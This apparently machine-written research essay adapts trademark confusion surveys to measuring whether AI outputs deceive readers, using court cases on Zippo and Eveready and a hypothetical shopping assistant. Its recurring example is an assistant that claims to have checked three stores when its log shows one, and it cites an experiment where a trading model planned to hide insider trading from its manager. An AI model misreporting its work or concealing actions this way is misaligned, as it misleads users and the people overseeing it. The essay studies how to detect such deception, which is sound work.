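# Measuring whether AI outputs deceive with the methods of trademark confusion surveys

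## Confusion surveys and honesty evaluations: the background

In a trademark confusion survey, ordinary buyers look at a product or advertisement and say what they believe about it. Lawyers in the United States commission these surveys for lawsuits, often to show that one company's name, packaging or design makes people think they are buying from another company. Courts have spent about sixty years working out when to trust the answers. AI outputs also sometimes give readers false beliefs, and researchers might be able to use the same method to measure how often AI systems deceive.

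A trademark is a word, name, symbol or design that shows buyers where a product comes from. The Lanham Act, the main federal trademark statute, makes a seller liable for using someone else's mark, or a close imitation of it, in a way that is likely to confuse or deceive. Courts apply a test called likelihood of confusion, which asks whether buyers are likely to be mistaken about who makes, sponsors or approves a product. Judges weigh a list of factors that varies slightly among appeals courts but always includes the similarity of the marks and any evidence that buyers actually make the mistake. A survey can supply that evidence. In one case described in *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025), McDonald's sued a restaurant called McBagel's, and the judge found likelihood of confusion based on a telephone survey.

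### How courts came to accept surveys

Judges did not always want survey evidence, because they worried about hearsay and about letting a few hundred people represent millions. Both worries came up when the lighter manufacturer Zippo sued an importer, Rogers, over a near copy of its lighter. By the time of the trial, 191 people had mailed Rogers lighters to Zippo for free repair. A research firm hired by Zippo had also shown about 500 smokers a Rogers lighter, with the Rogers name stamped on the bottom, and asked them what brand it was. Judge Feinberg (1963) records in *Zippo Manufacturing Company v. Rogers Imports, Inc* that 34.7% thought it was a Zippo.

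Rogers objected that the survey was hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts distrust hearsay because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker, and none of the 500 smokers came to court. Feinberg admitted the survey anyway, on two grounds. First, an answer like "I think this is a Zippo" expresses a present state of mind, and the hearsay rule already had an exception for such statements. Second, a judge could admit any kind of hearsay if it was both necessary and trustworthy. The survey was necessary because the issue was the state of mind of some 115 million adult smokers, and calling eighty of them as witnesses would prove less than a proper sample. It was trustworthy because respondents had nothing to remember, very little to misperceive and only a simple answer to give. They could still lie, but members of the public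 with no interest in the matter "have no reason to falsify their feelings". Unfair or leading questions would destroy that trustworthiness, so on this ground admission depends on how well the researchers did their work.

The mathematical answer to the worry about sampling is that a random sample's margin of error depends on the number of people sampled, not the size of the population, unless the sample is a sizeable fraction of that population. Diamond and colleagues imagine a random sample of 400 dentists, 20% of whom wrongly believe that a toothpaste named Goldgate comes from the makers of Colgate. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400), or about 4 percentage points, so the true share probably lies between 16% and 24%. The same calculation for Zippo's 34.7% also gives about 4 points, though the actual margin is probably somewhat larger because the firm drew its respondents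 in neighbourhood clusters.

Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975, settled both matters. An expert may rely on facts or data "of a type reasonably relied upon by experts in the particular field". Experts in marketing and social science rely on surveys, so surveys qualify, and the judge is left to assess the "validity of the techniques employed", in the words of the drafters' note that Diamond and colleagues quote. The rule would still exclude some opinions. The same note, as reproduced in Justia's *Rule 704*, gives the example of an "accidentologist" who works out the point of impact in a car crash from what bystanders said.

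Rule 702 governs the expert who presents the survey. Under the text in force since December 2023, printed in the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence, Rule 702* (2023), the party calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. An earlier official note to the rule repeats a checklist from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert*. It covers whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. According to the note, courts seldom reject experts. They usually admit even a weak survey, and the other side then attacks it in front of the judge or jury, who may give it little weight.

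Surveys are now so common in trademark cases that omitting one can hurt the plaintiff's case. Diamond and colleagues report that several courts have inferred from a missing survey that a proper one would have gone against the plaintiff.

### What judges are told to check

Diamond and colleagues' guide is a chapter in the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition*, by Kagan, Kaye and colleagues (2025), a handbook for federal judges that the Federal Judicial Center publishes with the National Academies. Most of the chapter covers ways a survey can go wrong.

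A judge should look first at whether the respondents belong to the relevant population (usually prospective buyers of that kind of product) and then at how the survey firm found them. Most trademark surveys now recruit from commercial online panels, whose members sign up to answer questionnaires for pay. The guide accepts these panels if the expert can explain how the sample might differ from the population, but it does not accept polls that anybody may join. A large sample does not remove the bias of self-selection. A self-selected web survey by the National Geographic Society drew 50,000 responses, and its Canadian respondents still differed markedly from those in a random telephone survey.

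Survey questions must be clear and must not lead respondents toward an answer. When researchers asked people how many days a week they had butter, some respondents wondered whether margarine counted, and reported butter use fell sharply once the question excluded it. The standard remedy is to try the questionnaire on a small group, typically 25 to 75 people, before the real survey. One court threw out a questionnaire to prison administrators because it opened by asking for their help in defending the state prison department's policy. Surveys should also be double-blind, so that neither the respondents nor any interviewers know who is paying for the survey or what it is for. Lawyers may help frame relevant questions but should stay out of the interviews and the tabulation.

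Inattention is a particular problem in online surveys because nobody watches the respondents. Researchers can list products that do not exist and remove people who say they bought them. They can also ask respondents to explain an earlier answer and remove those who type gibberish, but someone has to read the explanations. A court in Illinois doubted one survey partly because the expert seemed never to have looked at the explanations, which included "cool" and "LOL".

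The last requirement is disclosure, which supports all the others. Diamond and colleagues list twelve items that a survey report should contain, including the sponsor, the target population, the recruitment method, the numbers of people who refused or dropped out, the exact questions with screenshots, the rules for discarding answers, the coding instructions for free text, and the survey's limitations. The opposing side should generally also get the raw data on request, with names removed. This includes data from respondents whom the expert excluded for poor quality, with the reason for each exclusion.

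### What an opposing expert does with it

The raw data let an opposing expert redo the analysis. In a dispute over a Tropicana orange juice advertisement, the plaintiff's expert told the court that 43% of respondents thought the juice was fresh-squeezed. The judge recounted the same written answers and got no more than 15%. (A higher court later reversed the decision on other grounds.) The figures differed because the expert and the judge sorted the answers into categories differently, and a reader who had only the expert's percentage could not have seen this.

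Opponents also attack a survey's design. At the lighter trial, Rogers brought its own expert and argued, among other things, that the interviews should have taken place in shops rather than homes, that respondents were guessing, and that real buyers would see the lighter on a display card with the Rogers name in large letters. Judge Feinberg answered that interviewing in shops would have made a national sample practically impossible. He thought the complaint about guessing was fair for some questions in a companion survey, in which smokers saw a Zippo with its markings removed. In that survey, 42.6% said they were certain it was a Zippo, and another 16% said so when follow-up questions allowed a looser answer. He relied on the first figure and gave the second little weight. He conceded that the display card would probably have reduced the 34.7%, but over a third of the people who mistook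 the Rogers lighter for a Zippo had done so despite seeing the Rogers name on it. He therefore accepted the survey but discounted its result.

Parties do not have to present a survey that comes out badly for them, and Diamond and colleagues note that lawyers wait for the results before deciding whether the expert will testify. Cross-examination therefore improves the surveys that reach a courtroom but does not address the ones that parties withhold.

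### Language models and honesty evaluations

A language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of writing, then use human ratings and other feedback to train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Many current products also let the model search the web, open pages or run code, and the surrounding software can log each step. This log is separate from the text the user reads, and the two can conflict.

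An honesty evaluation is a test meant to measure whether an AI model lies or misleads. The three kinds relevant here are belief-statement tests, judge models and simulated listeners. None of them, in its basic form, involves asking human readers what an output led them to believe.

Honesty evaluations also rarely face an opposing expert like Rogers's. A laboratory that tests its own model chooses the prompts, the scoring rule and the exclusions. It may publish much of this, and outside groups run their own tests, but normally nobody who would benefit from a worse result has a right to see the transcripts. *ASSERT* (2026), which proposes a procedure for auditing AI systems, illustrates why those choices matter with an audit of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for deception in conversation. With the initial settings, 82% of the transcripts complied with a ten-criterion rubric. The study then keeps GPT-5.5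 fixed and varies the simulated user, the judge and the standard of evidence, because the reported rate depends on those settings as well as on the model. Researchers who test their own result this way are being careful, but an opposing expert would search harder for the setting that most undermines it.

### A shopping assistant and its log

Suppose someone asks an AI shopping assistant to find a pair of headphones. The assistant names a product and its price and writes, "I checked three stores and this is today's lowest price." Its log shows that it opened only one store's page. This example is simple enough to use through every step of a survey.

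A reader of that sentence might believe that the assistant compared three stores, which the log shows is false. The reader might also believe that no other store sells the headphones for less today. That could be true, since the one store the assistant checked may be the cheapest, and a researcher would need the other stores' prices for that day to find out. Some readers may skip the sentence, or disbelieve it, and buy the headphones because they like the colour. The log and the wording establish that the assistant wrote something untrue, but not how many people it misled or whether any of them would have shopped differently.

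Trademark and advertising lawyers use surveys to test whether people have been misled. In an Eveready survey, people see one product and answer open questions about it, while in a Squirt survey they compare products. Control groups let researchers subtract the errors people would make anyway, and materiality tests check whether a mistake affects a decision. Could these designs measure how often AI outputs leave people with false beliefs that matter, and would they catch anything that honesty evaluations miss?

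### Has anyone done this already?

Apparently, no published study has run a complete Eveready or Squirt survey on AI outputs as a test of deception. Searches of research papers and the open web in December 2026 found none, but they did not cover law reviews or court dockets, where one could exist. Some writing does connect AI with likelihood of confusion, but on a different subject. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) discusses software that looks for conflicting marks, and warns that the software may predict too much confusion because it lacks a human sense of context.

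Several experiments have used parts of the confusion survey design. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment in which 1,192 people rated 20 statements as true or false, saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise each rating. The study had human respondents, known facts, and a comparison between honest and deceptive AI explanations. But respondents judged statements the researchers supplied instead of saying in their own words what a message told them, so the study could miss a belief that the message only implied. The researchers had also deliberately prompted the model GPT-3 to produce the deceptive explanations.

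The same goes for two newer studies. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the assistant was told to persuade the user of a given answer and was allowed to lie. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the model was randomly assigned to argue for or against it. These experiments measure how persuasive a model can be when told to persuade. The shopping assistant had no such instructions, and a survey of its customers would start from the message they received.

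*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is closer to a commercial setting. People rated a belief, talked with GPT-4o, which in some conditions was pursuing a hidden incentive, and then rated the belief again. But the beliefs were statements such as "AI tools in education can be beneficial for learning", and no log or document could show that a person who agrees with that has been misled.

Users who are asked directly about deception can report only the deceptions they noticed. *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* surveyed 220 people about misleading information from ChatGPT, and the types they had met most often were over-simplified and outdated answers. Someone who still believes the assistant's false claim that it checked three stores would not report it in such a survey.

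Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes the study closest to the headphones example. Seventy people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, and the summaries made people more likely to buy. In separate tests, the models changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases. To connect these two findings, researchers running a confusion survey would ask readers what they understood about the product from the summary and check their answers against the reviews.

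## What counts as deception: the speaker's intent, the false statement or the misled reader

People call a message deceptive for at least three reasons. The speaker may have intended someone to believe something false, the statement may be false, or the audience may form a false belief. All three are present when a shopping assistant knowingly describes two store visits that never happened and the reader believes the account. But each can occur without the others, and a test that detects one may miss the rest.

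If deception is defined by intent, a speaker deceives by trying to make someone believe something the speaker thinks is false, even if the attempt fails. If it is defined by the statement, a false statement is deceptive regardless of what the speaker intended or the reader believed. If it is defined by effect, a message deceives when it causes people to hold a false belief, even if every word is true and the speaker didn't mean to mislead.

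### Philosophers on lying and deceiving

Philosophers usually define lying and deceiving separately. According to the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar makes a statement to another person, believes that it is false, and intends the other person to believe that it is true. The statement itself can be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies to his guards by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery. The lie can also fail to convince anyone, as when a girl who knows she has homework tells her friend she has none and the friend doesn't believe her.

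Under the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This requires both intent and effect, so nobody has been deceived until someone holds a false belief. It does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. A man who is not a police officer can deceive people by wearing the uniform. A woman whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week can deceive him by answering, truthfully, that the ex has been ill for a fortnight, and not mentioning her date with the ex last night. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

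Philosophers disagree about whether deception has to be intentional. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul assumes it is about C. S. Lewis. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan would say that Steffi deceived Paul by accident. Thomas Carson would say that she only misled him, because he uses "mislead" for causing false beliefs with or without intent and "deceive" only for doing so intentionally. James Mahon also requires intent, and adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence, so causing it with a drug or an electric shock would not count.

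Chisholm and Feehan's definition is also broader because it covers causing or allowing someone to lose a true belief or never acquire one. An assistant could deceive in their sense just by not mentioning that it had checked only one store. Mahon answers that keeping people ignorant is different from giving them a false belief. A survey can record that difference by letting respondents say they don't know how many stores the assistant checked.

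Carson also loosens the traditional requirement that the deceiver believe the claim is false, and asks only that the deceiver not believe it is true. On this definition, a man who knows nothing about the state of a bridge deceives someone if he convinces them that it is safe when it is dangerous. In the headphones example, an assistant that has seen one store's price may have no belief either way about the others. If it sets out to convince a reader that the price is today's lowest when it is not, it meets Carson's definition but not the traditional one.

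AI researchers are split over intent in much the same way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, defines deception without reference to intent, as signals from a system that lead people to false beliefs and to actions that benefit the system. A confusion survey could test for the false beliefs, but showing a benefit to the system would take other evidence.

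### Three kinds of law against deception

Lawmakers have had to choose between these notions too. *Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (Klass, 2012) sorts American law on deception between private parties into three methods.

Interpretive laws prohibit untrue statements, so a court has to decide what a statement meant and whether it was true. The meaning can include implied claims, which readers take from a message that does not state them literally. In one case, the buyer of an oil storage facility repeatedly asked Texaco about leaks. Texaco disclosed one leak but left out others, and the court held that its answer could imply there were no more.

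Purpose-based laws apply to acts done in order to mislead. The owner of a ship with a rotten hull kept the ship in the water so that the buyer would not see the damage. He told no lie, but a purpose-based law would still cover what he did, unless he had kept the ship there only because the dry dock was full.

Causal-predictive laws depend on how a practice affects, or is likely to affect, people's beliefs. The Federal Trade Commission gave about 800 recent mortgage customers one of two disclosure forms and tested how well they understood the loan. It concluded that a new format would leave borrowers better informed, without finding that the old form was false or that anyone had designed it to deceive.

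Klass places the consumer surveys that courts use in false-advertising cases under the causal-predictive method, and confusion surveys belong there too. The Zippo survey, for example, measured what smokers believed about the lighter, not what the importer meant by its design.

Courts use all three methods in false-advertising cases under the Lanham Act. If an advertisement is literally false, courts presume that it deceives, so the plaintiff normally needs no survey. If it is literally true but allegedly implies something false, courts usually want evidence of what consumers understood. If a company spent heavily on a deliberate attempt to deceive, several courts have presumed that the attempt worked. Klass defends this mixture partly on cost, because a good survey is expensive and a judge can identify a literal falsehood without one. By the same reasoning, a survey of the headphones answer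 is worth paying for only to learn how many readers believed it, or what they took a less explicit sentence to mean.

Part of Klass's case for surveys applies less well to chatbots. He argues that judges struggle to say what an advertisement implies because it is not part of a conversation: nobody asked a question, and thousands of different people see the same message. A chatbot's answer does follow a question, so if a user asks for the cheapest price anywhere and the chatbot gives one store's price without comment, a judge could probably reason as the court did about Texaco's leaks. But people may have quite different ideas of what a chatbot does when it "checks" a store, and one judge's reading would not show those differences.

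Surveys are also limited in what they can test. Klass argues that causal-predictive methods work only on things that recur in much the same form, because researchers have to reproduce whatever they test and the cost makes sense only when spread over many transactions. His counterexample is a dance school that allegedly flattered a widow for sixteen months until she had bought 2,302 hours of lessons. Researchers could test the effect of the school's bronze, silver and gold medals, but not of her whole relationship with her instructors. Some AI outputs recur, as advertisements do. A shopping assistant may say "I checked three stores" in thousands of answers, and a survey can test that phrase. A long, personal conversation with one user is harder to test as a whole because, like the widow's relationship with her instructors, it isn't repeated with other people.

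### Four versions of the headphones answer

If the details of the shopping example change, the assistant's answer can count as deception under one notion but not another. In all four versions below, the assistant obtained a price from only one store.

In the first case, the assistant writes in its working notes that it checked one store but will say three so that the user stops looking, and readers believe the claim. In the second, the notes and the claim are the same, but readers dismiss the claim as sales talk. In the third, a faulty search tool reports that three store pages loaded, and the assistant passes this on in good faith to readers who believe it. In the fourth, the assistant tries three stores, gets a price from one, and writes, "I looked at three stores, and this is the lowest price I found." That is literally true, but readers conclude that it compared three prices.

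| Version | Intention to mislead? | False statement? | Misled readers? | Tests that could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie that readers believe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Belief-statement test, comparison with the log, survey |
| A lie that nobody believes | Yes | Yes | No | Belief-statement test, comparison with the log |
| An honest mistake that misleads | No | Yes | Yes | Comparison with the log, survey |
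| A literally true sentence that misleads | Only if the assistant chose the wording to mislead | No | Yes | Survey |

A belief-statement test compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. It detects when a model says something it does not believe, which is evidence, but not proof, that the model intends to mislead. It would miss the literally true sentence unless the researchers thought to ask how many prices the assistant had compared. The survey also needs the log, or some other record of what is actually true, because respondents' answers show what they believe, not whether they are right.

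Under the traditional philosophical definition, an assistant clearly deceives only when a reader believes its lie, or when it misleads a reader with a literally true sentence worded for that purpose. A survey could give identical results for a believed lie and an honest mistake, since readers see the same sentence in both cases. The developer would learn how many people the sentence misled, but not whether to retrain the model or repair the search tool.

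### The argument for measuring the effect

If a survey cannot tell a lie from a mistake, why measure deception this way? The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Deception does harm through the false beliefs it leaves people with.
2. Researchers can observe those beliefs by asking people.
3. Whether a model intends to deceive is disputed.
4. So researchers should measure deception by its effect on what people believe.

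The claim about harm is plausible for the headphones. A buyer who thinks the assistant compared three stores may stop looking and pay too much, but one who ignores that statement loses nothing. The Federal Trade Commission likewise looks for practices likely to mislead consumers in ways that affect their decisions.

But a lie that fails is still evidence about the model. An assistant that invents store visits for sceptical shoppers may do the same for trusting ones, or about something more important than headphones, and a survey of the sceptics would not detect the problem. Some philosophers also think that lying is wrong regardless of the beliefs it causes. *False Advertising Law and New Private Law* (Klass, 2020) quotes Seana Shiffrin, who argues that if lying were generally acceptable, people would lose a reliable way to tell true from false. A survey therefore cannot replace tests of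 the model itself, because it measures only the harm that particular outputs do to particular readers.

The claim that researchers can observe beliefs has better support. Courts have relied on it since Zippo, and *The Psychology of Misleadingness* (Wilkinson-Ryan, 2025) calls whether a representation is misleading an "explicitly empirical" question. Wilkinson-Ryan gave 1,501 Americans one of three scenarios about a refrigerator, car insurance or a bank account. In one version, an advertisement offered a refrigerator for $499 and gave the total cost as $623 in smaller print, and 90.5% of respondents agreed that it was misleading. But those respondents were judging the advertisement. A confusion survey would show people the advertisement and ask what the refrigerator costs, and the share giving the wrong price could be much lower.

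A survey can also detect a false belief without showing what caused it. Suppose the assistant writes, "I checked one store, and others may charge less." A hurried reader could notice only the price and assume that it is the lowest available. The survey would record the same false belief that the lie produces, even though the answer was careful and true. Researchers can remove much of this problem by showing the careful version to a control group. Even then, they should count the readers who learned something true as well as those who were misled, because, as Klass points out, the same advertisement may inform some people and mislead others.

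Whether deception requires intent is disputed. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a machine that tosses two fair coins. One determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces that it will tell the user. A quarter of the time it announces that it will make the trade and hide it. This looks like deceit, but nothing in the machine selected that output for its effect on anyone.

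Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want to detect deception that is intended to change what someone believes, such as a poker player's bluff. Animals can mislead without that intention. A stick insect fools predators with its body, an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, with no idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues argue that telling intentional deception apart from a learned reflex requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals that the evidence may not settle.

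Although an AI's intent is disputed, researchers may still be able to find evidence of it. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Researchers could try this on the shopping assistant by telling it that the user already believes it checked three stores. If it then stops making the claim, creating that belief was probably its reason for making it. Shkolnikov suggests comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that do not. An assistant that is merely careless should sometimes say it checked one store when it checked three. If it only ever exaggerates, carelessness is a poor explanation, although a habit picked up in training could produce the same pattern. In experiments on open models, Shkolnikov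 also found that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

Models sometimes write down a plan to deceive. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model playing a stock trader acted on an insider tip and then had to report to its manager. Its written reasoning included "I can't admit to acting on insider information", followed by a plan to avoid suspicion. Shkolnikov objects that the experimenters supplied the role and the pressure, so the model may have been continuing their story rather than pursuing its own goal. This distinction matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, but it matters much less to a user misled by such a report.

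So intent is hard to establish, but evidence can help, and a measure based only on effect can blame the speaker for the reader's error. American courts have faced this problem with a baby formula sold as "1st Choice of Doctors". Evidence suggested that most consumers took this to mean that most doctors chose the product, when it could mean that more doctors chose it than any rival. Judge Frank Easterbrook suggested that the literal meaning protected the company. Shiffrin disagrees. She argues that shoppers see too many claims to analyse each one, and that companies that profit from mass markets should take some responsibility for the mistakes their advertising causes.

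Shiffrin's reasoning applies fairly well to a shopping assistant, because people use one to avoid visiting the stores themselves. It is harder to apply to the careful answer that warned about other stores. Ordinary people seem to treat whether someone was misled and who is to blame as separate questions. More than half of Wilkinson-Ryan's respondents agreed both that the advertisement was misleading and that the customer was to blame. Researchers who survey AI outputs can also separate misleading from blame by reporting the share of readers who were misled, in Carson's sense of "mislead", and using tests of the model to assess its honesty.

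## Asking openly about one output: the Eveready format and false-advertising surveys

A survey meant to measure what people believe must not suggest the belief in its questions. The Eveready format tries to avoid this by showing people a single product and asking them to say in their own words who puts it out. It is named after a lawsuit over the Eveready battery brand, in which two courts drew opposite conclusions from the same survey answers.

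### The lamp survey and the bulb survey

Union Carbide sold batteries, flashlights and small bulbs under the name EVEREADY, and from 1966 its sales of these products exceeded $100 million a year. In 1969 a Chicago company called Ever-Ready Incorporated began importing miniature bulbs for reading lamps in packs marked "Ever-Ready". It also imported lamps marked with that name. Union Carbide sued, and its expert, Thomas Fitzpatrick, ran one survey about the lamps and another about the bulbs.

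In the lamp survey, interviewers turned away anyone who worked in the lamp or bulb business and showed the remaining 1,009 people a picture of an Ever-Ready lamp. They asked, "Who do you think puts out the lamp shown here?" and then, "What makes you think so?" Finally, they asked each person to "name any other products put out by the same concern", meaning the company the person had in mind.

In the bulb survey, 1,014 people saw a pack of Ever-Ready bulbs and answered the same questions about "these mini-bulbs". Before asking about other products, though, the interviewers asked whether people had "seen or heard of any advertising" by the company behind the bulbs, and what they remembered of it. The appeal opinion, by Pell (1976), in *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-ready Incorporated*, lists the answers that Union Carbide counted as confusion:

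| Answer | Lamp survey | Bulb survey |
|---|---|---|
| Named Union Carbide | 6 (0.6%) | 13 (1.3%) |
| Named its products, such as batteries | 551 (54.6%) | 545 (53.7%) |
| Connected the bulbs with its advertising | Not asked | 57 (5.6%) |
| Total | 557 (55.2%) | 615 (60.6%) |

Hardly anyone named Union Carbide, so the case depended on the people who said "batteries". The importer did not sell batteries, so someone who thought the lamp came from a company that also made batteries had probably taken the lamp for an EVEREADY product, even if they had never heard of Union Carbide. Trademark law counts this as confusion because buyers often rely on a brand without knowing which company owns it.

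### Why the two courts disagreed

In *Union Carbide Corporation v. Ever-Ready Inc*, the trial judge, Marshall (1975), gave the surveys "little, if any, weight". About 600 people in the bulb survey had said that "Ever-Ready" put out the bulbs and explained that they had read the name on the pack. Marshall thought this proved only that they could read, and Fitzpatrick conceded under cross-examination that such answers did not help.

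Marshall also thought the request for other products was leading. In the bulb survey, 179 people said they didn't know who put out the bulbs, but 48 of them went on to name batteries or flashlights. An earlier court had similarly rejected a survey about "Cadillac" boats because people who had no idea who made the boats thought of cars once asked what else the company made. Fitzpatrick agreed in the witness box that the Cadillac questions were leading, then took it back after a recess.

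The advertising question was harder to defend. Union Carbide had spent more than $50 million promoting EVEREADY products, while the importer had hardly advertised its bulbs, so the question could remind people of only one company. Fitzpatrick had left the question out of the lamp survey because he feared it would look biased.

The appeal court reversed the decision. Pell agreed that "Ever-Ready" alone proved nothing, but held that anyone who then named Union Carbide's products was confused. The 48 people who first said they didn't know might not have known the company's name. Pell also thought the Cadillac survey was a poor comparison, because two college students had questioned only about 150 people, many of whom knew nothing about boats.

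Pell rejected the 57 answers about advertising, which brought the bulb survey down to 55.0%, almost the same as the lamp survey. This gave some reassurance, but not proof, that the advertising question had not biased the other answers. The question could have reminded people of EVEREADY just before they named other products. Even after also subtracting the 48 people who first said they didn't know, 510 of the 1,014 remain, or about 50%.

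Jerre Swann, a retired trademark lawyer, argues in a history of confusion surveys in The Trademark Reporter (2023) that the appeal court missed the main problem. In Swann's view, EVEREADY was so famous for batteries that the name on the lamp would make people think of batteries no matter who made the lamp. The surveys had no control group to show how many answers came from the brand's fame alone. Swann still thinks the appeal court reached the right result, because the names were nearly identical and the importer's own lawyer had told the trial court that everybody thinks of batteries when they hear the name. Courts now treat the lamp survey, without the advertising question, as the standard model.

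The 48 people matter for AI outputs too. Someone who reads the shopping assistant's answer may pay no attention to how many stores it checked until a researcher asks about stores, and may then look back at the text, find "three" and repeat it. So researchers should report separately how many people mentioned a false belief unprompted and how many expressed it only after being asked about the subject.

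### The dispute over "What makes you think so?"

Without a control group, the only evidence of why people had answered as they did was their own explanation. R. Charles Henn, another trademark lawyer, suggests in the same issue of The Trademark Reporter that this may be why Fitzpatrick's surveys asked people to explain their answers. Most confusion surveys still do, although they now also have control groups.

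Henn would like experts to consider dropping the question because it asks people what caused their perceptions. He relies on experiments by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people often cannot tell what caused their own reactions. When asked, they offer a plausible explanation. It may be right, but their confidence doesn't show whether it is. Henn does accept questions about the perceptions themselves, such as which company people think makes a product.

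Courts have made the problem worse by giving weight to these explanations. In a 1999 dispute over packaging, a judge disregarded most of the confused respondents because they mentioned features that nobody claimed were infringing. In 2007 another judge discounted both sides' surveys because neither side had asked respondents to explain their answers.

Swann agrees that a control group is the right way to establish cause, but would keep the question because some judges expect it and the answers can help interpret a survey. He represented Adidas in disputes over athletic shoes with two or four stripes. In survey after survey, 35% or more of respondents thought Adidas made the shoes, and many gave the stripes as their reason. Swann took those answers as a sign that the shoes had reminded people of Adidas's three stripes.

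Henn is right about cause, but respondents' explanations are still worth reading in a survey about AI. Suppose two people believe that the shopping assistant compared several stores. One says, "It told me it checked three." The other says, "These things search the whole internet." The second person may have believed this before reading the answer, so correcting the sentence in the answer might not change their mind. Neither explanation proves that the sentence caused the belief, but if many people mention the whole internet, researchers learn of a belief they may not have expected.

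### How much the wording matters

Experts have adapted Union Carbide's questions in many ways. They may ask who "makes" a product, who "makes or puts it out", or whether its maker has another company's approval. One appeal court criticised a survey for asking whether companies were connected "in any way", because the phrase encouraged people to look for any link, however remote.

DeRosia (2019), in *Fixing Ever-Ready*, tested whether such differences matter. DeRosia identified variants of the Eveready questions in twenty surveys by prominent experts and compared the variants' effects in four experiments. Seemingly trivial differences consistently changed the results, by enough that an expert's choice of wording could easily put a survey above or below the level of confusion that courts traditionally require. The effects appeared both in "reading tests", where people can still see the product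 as they answer, and in "memory tests", where they cannot.

An expert could therefore help a client by choosing a favourable wording, perhaps without noticing. DeRosia proposes giving each side a standard questionnaire that works against it. Plaintiffs, who commission about two thirds of these surveys and usually want to show confusion, would use wording that tends to yield lower estimates of it, and defendants would use wording that tends to yield higher ones. DeRosia calls these versions "known-conservative" because experiments have established how each one biases the result. An expert who used a different version would have to explain why.

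The same rule would suit AI companies that survey their own products. They would use the wording that tends to find more misled readers, and their critics would use the wording that tends to find fewer. But DeRosia tested questions about who makes a product, and the results may not carry over to questions about what an assistant did. Until someone runs similar experiments on AI outputs, researchers could give half their respondents one reasonable wording and the other half another, and publish both results.

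### Brands that people barely know

Respondents in an Eveready survey see only the newer product, so they can confuse it with an older one only if they remember the older one. Some experts have therefore reserved the format for brands that people name unprompted. Hal Poret, a survey expert, tested this restriction with invented products whose names resembled those of brands that few people name unprompted. He found a good deal of confusion and concluded that an Eveready survey does not require people to know the older brand.

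Isaacson and Botner (2021), in *When to Conduct an Eveready Survey*, suspected that people knew Poret's brands well once reminded of them. They asked 571 people to name every brand they could think of in a category, then say which brands on a list they had heard of. They also ran an Eveready survey of 300 people, using brands that fewer people recognised. The table combines their results with Poret's confusion figures for Fanta, Kix and Fila.

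| Product shown | Existing brand | Named the brand unprompted | Recognised it on a list | Confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanta juice | Fanta soda | 27.5% | 93.0% | 56.0% |
| Kixx snack bars | Kix cereal | 3.9% | 79.5% | 25.0% |
| Pheela sneakers | Fila sneakers | 8.4% | 78.9% | 30.5% |
| Jones juice | Jones soda | 3.0% | 35.5% | 18.0% |
| PF Phlyers sneakers | PF Flyers sneakers | 0.6% | 30.1% | 5.0% |
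| Maepoe snack bars | Maypo cereal | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |

The most useful comparison is between Kix and Jones. Roughly equal numbers of people named them unprompted, but more than twice as many recognised Kix as Jones, and more people confused Kix with the invented product. Isaacson and Botner conclude that the format suits a lesser-known brand if enough people recognise it when reminded. The evidence covers only six brands, though, and neither confusion survey had a control group. Some invented names may also have resembled the originals more closely than others.

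A low figure may be accurate. If shoppers have never heard of Maypo, a snack bar called Maepoe probably won't remind them of it. But the figure would be misleading if shoppers normally saw both products on the same shelf, where they could compare the names without remembering either. Lawyers use another format for that situation.

Recognition matters less for most AI outputs. A reader can believe that the assistant checked three stores without having heard of any of them, because the claim is on the screen.

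### From who made it to what it says

The people who saw the lamp were mistaken about who made it. Someone who uses the shopping assistant usually knows which assistant wrote the answer, but may be mistaken about what it did or what the headphones cost elsewhere. Most deception by AI systems is probably of this second kind, so the closest method used in court is the false-advertising survey, in which people see an advertisement and report what they understood from it. These surveys are closely related to trademark surveys. Diamond and Franklyn point out in *Trademark Surveys* that both kinds of case depend on how consumers are likely to perceive something.

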